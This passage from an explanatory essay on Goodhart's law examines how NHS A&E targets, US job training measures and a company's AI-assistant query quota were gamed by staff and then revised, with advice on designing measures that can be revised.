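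The rule also gives hospitals no reason to hurry a patient who has already passed four hours. This mattered little when one patient in twenty waited that long, but in major departments two in five now do. The share of patients staying 12 hours or more has risen from about 3 per cent before the pandemic to about 10 per cent. The National Audit Office estimates that more than 500,000 people stayed over 24 hours in 2025, although NHS England doubts the quality of those data. Official statisticians found that patients who wait 12 hours or more are twice as likely to die within 30 days as those who wait two. Sicker people take longer to treat, which may explain some of the difference.

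The national percentage can improve even if major departments do not, because it includes clinics for minor injuries, which meet the target for about 96 per cent of patients. If these clinics saw 10 more patients for every 100 now counted nationally, the national figure would rise from 74.9 to 76.8 per cent without anyone in a major department leaving sooner.

Performance looks even better when measured by the number of patients dealt with in time. NHS England's *Busiest summer ever for NHS but A&Es see record numbers* (2026) announced a record number of people dealt with within four hours. In 2011–12 there were 21.5 million attendances, so a 95 per cent success rate would have meant 20.4 million people dealt with in time. In 2025–26 there were 28 million attendances, so a rate of 74.9 per cent meant 21 million.

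### Ten measures instead of one

In March 2019 Stephen Powis, then NHS England's medical director, proposed replacing the target with a set of measures. In his review, he objected that the four-hour rule ignored how urgent a case was and how long people stayed after four hours, and that it encouraged hasty admissions just before the deadline. The new measures would include the time until a first assessment, the average time in the department, and how quickly people with conditions such as strokes and sepsis got treatment. By the end of 2020 the list had grown to ten measures, ranging from ambulance calls to stays of over 12 hours.

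Average length of stay and the four-hour target can rank hospitals in opposite orders. Suppose that at one hospital nine out of ten patients leave after 3 hours 50 minutes and the tenth stays for 20 hours. At another, five leave after two hours and five after five hours. The first hospital scores 90 per cent on the target and the second 50, but the average stay is about five and a half hours at the first and three and a half at the second. An hour saved for any patient reduces the average equally, so the average gives staff no reason to cluster departures just before a deadline.

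Using several measures also makes some tricks pointless. Keeping patients waiting in ambulances improves a hospital's four-hour figure, but would worsen a measure of how quickly it takes patients from ambulance crews. Using several measures works this way only where no single action can improve them all. Sending a patient to a ward too early, for example, could improve both the average stay and the 12-hour figure.

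Bevan and Hood's evidence counts against the larger set of measures. Star ratings already drew on about 50 kinds of target, yet a trust with three stars could contain a dangerously bad service, and one study found no relationship between a trust's stars and the quality of its adult intensive care. Bevan and Hood also conclude from Holmström and Milgrom's work that a large set of poor measures distorts effort, as a small set of good ones does. Someone has to decide how much weight to give each of the ten measures, and managers will attend to the ones they could be dismissed over.

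Fourteen trusts began testing the new measures in May 2019 and stopped reporting how many patients stayed over four hours. They resumed in 2023 (NHS England, 2026). The trial was a poor test of the two approaches because the pandemic began ten months into it and changed who came to hospital, and because outsiders could not compare the 14 trusts with the others on the old measure during the gap in reporting.

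Politics probably mattered more than the results. In September 2022 the new health secretary, Thérèse Coffey, ruled out changing the four-hour target, and the recovery plan of January 2023 set a goal of 76 per cent on the same measure. The target was a public promise, and there were almost twenty years of figures for it. The NHS was having its worst year on record, so dropping the target would have looked like hiding the failure. Patients can also check a four-hour limit against their own experience, which they can't do with an average.

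As a compromise, England has kept the four-hour target, and NHS England also publishes the share of patients who spend over 12 hours in A&E, which was 13.1 per cent in January 2026 according to NHS Providers. Neither measure covers what happens on the ward. The National Audit Office found too little national measurement of whether admitted patients get the right treatment at the right time. NHS England used to require the reasons for every delayed discharge but now collects them only for patients who have been in hospital for at least a week.

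## Revising a measure after people game it: job training and an AI usage quota

England has lowered its goals for emergency departments several times but still measures the share of patients dealt with within four hours. The American government changed the measures themselves in its job training programme several times between the early 1980s and 2000. The programme's history is a good test of whether a simple measure works as long as somebody keeps revising it.

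### Paying training centres for results

Under the Job Training Partnership Act of 1982, more than 620 local centres trained people on low incomes and others who had trouble finding work. The centres decided whom to admit and how to train them. The US Department of Labor set their performance measures, and centres that scored well received larger budgets. *Making Government Accountable* (Courty and Marschke, 2003) traces how those measures changed.

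The programme's goal was to raise what trainees could earn over the rest of their lives. To measure that, the Department needed to know what each trainee would have earned without the training. An experiment to estimate this at 16 centres took seven years and cost over $21 million. The Department therefore used a proxy, the share of trainees who had a job on the day the centre closed their case.

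Courty and Marschke (2011), in *The JTPA Incentive System*, report that the average award was worth 7 per cent of a centre's budget, and the largest 57 per cent. Few centres paid any of their award money to staff as bonuses, but a bigger budget meant more training for clients, and both managers and local mayors could present an award as proof of success.

To win an award, a centre had to beat a standard. The Department started from a score that three-quarters of centres would have exceeded in the previous two years, which was 62.4 per cent for adults in 1987. It then adjusted this figure for local conditions. Each extra point of unemployment lowered the standard by 0.623, and each extra percentage point of welfare recipients among the trainees lowered it by 0.276. A centre with unemployment 2 points above average and 10 points more welfare recipients than average would therefore face a standard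 of

62.4 − (2 × 0.623) − (10 × 0.276) = 58.4 per cent

The adjustment accounted for whom a centre enrolled but not what it taught them. Help with job applications can put someone in work faster than a long course, so centres may have preferred to offer it. Centres also gained by choosing people who would have found work anyway. In a sample of 6,500 adult trainees, between a quarter and a third already had a job when they started. Many still had the same job at the end, and each counted as a success.

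Some states added their own measures to correct for this. In 1988, nine of the 16 states the researchers studied rewarded centres for enrolling people such as school dropouts. Mississippi paid part of its award to centres that spent at least 85 per cent of their budgets, because a centre could raise its average score by enrolling only a few promising people and leaving money unspent.

### Choosing the day to count

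Under an earlier programme, centres decided when to close a case. They kept some unsuccessful trainees enrolled for two or three years after last seeing them, so those people never counted as failures. The new programme therefore required centres to close the case of anyone who had received no training for 90 days.

Centres learned to time case closures within the 90 days. If a trainee had a job on her last day of training, they usually closed her case at once, before she could lose the job. If she had no job, they waited and closed the case when she found one, or on the last day allowed if she didn't. Courty and Marschke estimate that employment rates would have been about a fifth lower if centres had closed every case on the last day of training.

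Centres might have used those 90 days to help people find work, but that doesn't explain what they did at the end of the financial year. Suppose a centre needs 64 per cent, has closed 100 cases, and is holding open the cases of ten people without jobs. It can close those ten now or leave them for next year's figures.

| Trainees with jobs among the 100 closed cases | Score if the centre holds the ten back | Score if it closes them now | Better choice |
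|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 45% | Close them, since it fails either way |
| 66 | 66% | 60% | Hold them back |
| 75 | 75% | 68% | Close them, since it passes either way |

Centres did tend to take unemployed trainees off their rolls sooner when their results were either very good or very bad against the standard. The incentive was strongest in states such as Georgia, which paid the whole award to any centre that met its standards and nothing more for exceeding them.

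The centres that timed their cases most carefully also produced the smallest earnings gains per trainee. In *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, Courty and Marschke (2004) concluded that this timing harmed the programme's true goal, and they think it did so by using resources that would otherwise have gone into training. Badly run centres may also both teach worse and put more effort into their scores, which would explain part of the pattern.

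### Does a reward weaken the link to the goal?

In *A General Test of Gaming*, Courty and Marschke made Goodhart's law testable by comparing the correlation between a measure and the goal before and after an organisation began to reward the measure. If the correlation falls, people are probably gaming the measure. The test is useful because people usually hide their gaming.

Suppose that, before the government rewards centres for placing trainees in jobs, three centres find jobs for 50, 60 and 70 per cent of their trainees and raise trainees' yearly earnings by $600, $800 and $1,000 respectively. The correlation between placement rate and earnings gain is 1. Once the reward begins, the first centre moves some of its teachers to managing case dates. Its placement rate rises to 75 per cent and its trainees' earnings gain falls to $500. Nothing changes at the other two centres, but the correlation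 is now −0.43, and the centre with the highest placement rate raises its trainees' earnings the least.

Courty and Marschke found evidence in data from a public organisation that the correlation did fall. But it can also fall without gaming. If every centre honestly improved and ended up placing about 70 per cent of its trainees, the small remaining differences would be mostly luck and would no longer predict earnings well. The test also requires an estimate of the goal itself, which the Department had found expensive to obtain.

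Courty and Marschke argue that an organisation can find out how easy a measure is to game only by trying it, because data from before the reward can't show this. They therefore think it isn't enough to choose measures that correlate strongly with the organisation's goals, as many researchers had advised governments to do.

### Two rounds of revision

Between 1988 and 1992 the Department replaced the measures it took on the day a case closed with measures covering the next three months, including how many weeks the trainee worked. Timing the closing day then helped less, because the result no longer depended on a single day.

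It also dropped a measure of spending per trainee placed in a job. Budgets were fixed, so a centre could improve this figure only by placing more people. Officials came to believe that the measure encouraged short, cheap services, and companies that sold classroom training had also lobbied to get rid of it.

In early 1994 Courty and Marschke surveyed centres by telephone about the three-month measures. Nine of the eleven managers who answered said case managers now kept track of trainees until the three months were over. One centre phoned trainees in weeks 2, 6, 10 and 13. Others paid for childcare, transport or clothes, and some pressed employers to keep trainees on. Every centre stopped contacting trainees after the thirteenth week. The revision may simply have shifted the centres' attention to a date three months later.

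In 2000, under a new law, the Department extended the period to six months, began comparing trainees' earnings before and after the programme, and surveyed trainees and employers. The comparison reduces the reward for enrolling people who already earn well. But people often sign up for training just after losing a job or some of their hours. If a woman who normally earns $1,500 a month enrols when she is earning $600 and later returns to $1,500, the measure shows a gain of $900 even if the training taught her nothing.

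With each revision, raising the score by indirect means became more expensive and probably somewhat more useful to trainees. Leaving a case open is free and doesn't help the trainee, whereas paying for three months of childcare may let a parent keep a job. Revision was a modest success, but it was slow, since the 90-day rule lasted about eight years and the three-month measures about ten. Courty and Marschke regard the changes as improvements, but they did not measure whether trainees' long-term earnings rose after each one.

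They also suggest measuring on a random day within a long window. Centres would not know when to prepare, so they would have to help trainees stay in work throughout. Tax authorities audit people at random for a similar reason.

### An AI quota at a medical-device company

A company can revise a measure much faster than a federal programme can. In *When Less Is More*, Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied a large Chinese medical device maker that lowered a target after three months.

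On 1 March 2025 the company gave its office, sales and research staff an AI assistant that could search its technical documents and customer records. By the end of the month only 14.8 per cent had tried it. The chief executive's office then required about 5,000 people to send the assistant at least 200 queries a month. The company warned staff the first time they missed the quota and fined them 200 yuan, about 2 per cent of average monthly pay, for repeated failures.

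The share of staff who had ever used the assistant rose to 46 per cent by the end of April and 59.1 per cent by the end of June. Nobody can say how much of the rise the quota caused, because it applied to every branch at once.

Of the people who used the assistant in a given month, 12 per cent sent exactly 200 queries and 95 per cent sent no more than 220. Users sent about 3 per cent of the month's queries on each working day in the first half of the month, and 7 or 8 per cent on each of the last few working days.

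The researchers had the text of every query. They counted a query as low quality if it exactly repeated an earlier one by the same person that month, or if it had nothing to do with work. An AI model judged whether queries related to the person's job, and its labels agreed well with those of human readers on a sample of 1,000. The researchers classed 31 per cent of queries as low quality. The true figure may be higher, because their definition would miss repeated queries with one word changed and work questions asked only to meet the quota.

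In July the company cut the quota from 200 queries to 100 after branches reported that staff found 200 too time-consuming. Under the lower quota, 18 per cent of queries were low quality. Staff bunched at the new number, with 11 per cent of users sending exactly 100, but a quarter sent more than 110.

### Comparing branches that switched with those that had not

Use might have changed after July anyway, because of the season or because staff were getting used to the tool. Gong and colleagues could allow for this because branches adopted the lower quota at different times. Head office announced it in a memo, and some branches waited for a formal notice. Of the 42 branches in the study, 19 switched in July and eight more later in the year, while 15 were still enforcing the old quota in December.

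The researchers used a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose staff in a branch that switched went from 95 queries a month to 70, while staff in a branch that hadn't switched went from 90 to 94. Then

effect = (70 − 95) − (94 − 90) = −29

The change in the second branch shows how the first would probably have changed without the switch. This assumes that both would have changed by the same amount, though they may start at different levels.

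The researchers estimated that the lower quota cut use by 28.7 queries per person per month, or about 30 per cent of the average. Low-quality queries fell by 26.0, about 90 per cent of the decline, and work-related queries fell by 2.7. The fall in work-related queries is too small to distinguish from zero, but the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 14 to a rise of 7. When the researchers allowed each branch its own trend over time, work-related queries fell by 8.7, and low-quality queries made up only about three-quarters of the decline.

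The average also combines two groups that responded differently. People who had been sending close to 200 queries cut their work-related queries by about 20 a month. The rest sent about 14 more work-related queries a month and fewer pointless ones.

The researchers also had monthly sales figures for more than 500 sales staff. Sales rose by about 7 per cent in branches that switched, with a plausible range of 1 to 14 per cent. A strong reward for the measured task may have taken time from selling, as in the multitask model of the worker with ten hours.

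The gain looks too large for that to be the whole explanation. Sales staff sent 28 fewer low-quality queries a month. In the same data, each extra low-quality query went with sales about 0.025 per cent lower, so 28 fewer would raise sales by

28 × 0.025 = 0.7 per cent

This is a tenth of the estimated gain. Gong and colleagues suggest that the lower quota may also have reduced the end-of-month rush, which could have interrupted normal sales work, but their data can't separate the possible causes.

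Branches were not randomly assigned to switch. The two groups had similar staff and similar use of the assistant beforehand, and their trends matched before the switch. Still, a branch that acts quickly on a memo may be better managed in other ways, or its staff may have complained more. The sales figures come from only eight branches, although dropping any one of them barely changes the result. The researchers had no measure of output for engineers or administrators, for whom the assistant might have been more or less useful.

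Head office cut the quota in response to complaints about time, without having looked at the queries. The cut removed a good deal of gaming that head office didn't know about. Head office could have found the gaming earlier from its own count of queries, because so many people stopping at exactly 200 is hard to explain any other way.

### Rankings of staff by AI use

Some technology companies ran into the same trouble in 2026 when they encouraged staff to use as many tokens as possible. A token is a piece of text about three-quarters of a word long. Heavy use is expensive, so rewarding it encourages staff to spend the company's money. Meta had an internal competition that rewarded high use, according to ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI 'tokenmaxxing' fades* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported in May that Amazon staff were running trivial tasks to climb a leaderboard. Employees had built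 the ranking, called Kirorank, and Amazon abolished it later that month, according to heise online's *Too much tokenmaxxing?*. The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks* reports that an executive told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI". By June, AT&T, Meta, Uber and Walmart were limiting how much AI their staff could use, which *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) attributes mainly to the cost.

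### What revision costs

If staff expect a good result to raise next year's target, they have a reason to hold back. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Suppose a saleswoman can sell up to 120 machines a year. She earns $10 for each machine above her target, which starts at 100 and then always equals the previous year's sales. If she sells a, b and c machines over three years, her total bonus is

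10 × (a − 100) + 10 × (b − a) + 10 × (c − b) = 10 × (c − 100)

Her sales in the first two years cancel out, so she earns $200 in total by selling 120 in the last year, whatever she sold before. With a target fixed at 100, she would earn $200 every year.

The job training programme mostly avoided this problem. Its standards also rose with past results, but they were based on the whole system's results, which any one of the 620 centres could hardly affect. At the medical-device company, some staff may have stopped near 200 because they feared a higher count would raise the quota, though the lack of any reward for sending more would also explain it.

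A company could promise not to change a target for two years. That would encourage the saleswoman, but it would also stop the company from correcting a bad target after three months. Gong and colleagues cite a 1988 analysis of the costs of breaking such commitments, by the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole. A promise never to raise the target would leave managers free to lower it. But if they lower it after complaints, staff will probably complain about the next target too, even if it is reasonable.

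Revising a measure can also make it harder to compare results over time, depending on what changes. The medical-device company kept counting queries in the same way, so researchers could compare use before and after. But when the Department of Labor moved from closing-day figures to three-month ones, the old and new scores no longer measured the same thing. An organisation can reduce this problem by recording both measures for a year and rewarding only the new one. In the English hospital trial, 14 trusts stopped reporting their four-hour figures, which made their later results harder to compare with earlier ones.

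A revision also does nothing if staff never hear about it. Fifteen of the 42 branches were still enforcing the old quota five months after head office lowered it.

None of this evidence shows that frequent revision is better than occasional revision. Both organisations revised their measures after they had reason to think something was wrong, and no study compares them with a similar organisation that revised every month. When companies retrain scoring algorithms very often, the results can swing back and forth if people respond strongly, and staff could respond to rapidly changing targets in the same way. The young technology firms that repeatedly deleted and rewrote their rules for entering new countries also could not tell whether each change was right.

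### Designing measures that will need revising

Manheim recommends that, before introducing a measure, the people in charge agree what they want and then set out how the measured activity is supposed to produce it. For the AI quota, that would have meant asking how a 150th query would help an engineer. He also advises trying to game the measure first, which would have helped here because somebody told to reach 200 queries by five o'clock would soon have thought of copying and pasting. This takes little effort, unlike the trial and error Courty and Marschke describe, but it will miss whatever only experienced staff would think of.

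Manheim also advises setting dates in advance to review a measure and check for behaviour that amounts to cheating. This would weaken the objection that each change breaks a promise, because staff would know from the start when changes might come.

A manager can also combine a number with human judgement, or use the number only as a minimum standard instead of something to maximise. The AI quota was a minimum standard, but people still gamed it because many of them had no use for 200 queries. A minimum probably causes less distortion when most people would reach it in their normal work.

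Manheim's last option is to stop measuring. Koning and Heinrich (2013) describe some governments that in effect did this, returning to fixed payments for social services after performance-based contracts distorted behaviour. The medical-device company could also have dropped its quota, but we can't tell from the study what would have happened, because no branch tried it.

Dan Davies returned to the subject in *trying to do something you probably shouldn't*, where he says he thinks worrying about Goodhart's law is often a sign that managers are interfering too much. He prefers to agree with a team on what it should produce and what it may spend, and leave the rest to the team. He admits that few managers can rely on such trust. For everyone else he endorses a summary that the AI model Claude wrote for another author, Jennifer Pahlka. It recommends using several overlapping measures, retiring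 and replacing them regularly, and treating a bad figure as a reason to investigate rather than punish.

Overlapping measures make gaming easier to detect. If a training centre's job figures rise but its trainees' earnings a year later don't, someone should look at how it closes cases. Retiring measures regularly gives people less time to learn how to game them, but it also makes results harder to compare over time, so it works best to replace measures in turn and always keep at least one old one. Using a figure only to start an investigation lowers the stakes, which should reduce both gaming and the ratchet effect.

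It lowers them only if staff believe that an investigation is not a punishment. In October 2026 Amazon told its engineers that using more AI doesn't necessarily mean doing better work, according to *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026). *A finding, not a failing (Amazon)* (Neely, 2026), a consultant's commentary, quotes the memo behind this guidance, which invites engineers to report where AI doesn't help them. The memo also recommends watching the lowest tenth of users to find teams that aren't adopting the tools. An engineer who has tried the tools carefully and found them useless for her work may be in that tenth alongside colleagues who never tried them. A manager can't tell from the usage figures which she is, so he would have to ask her.
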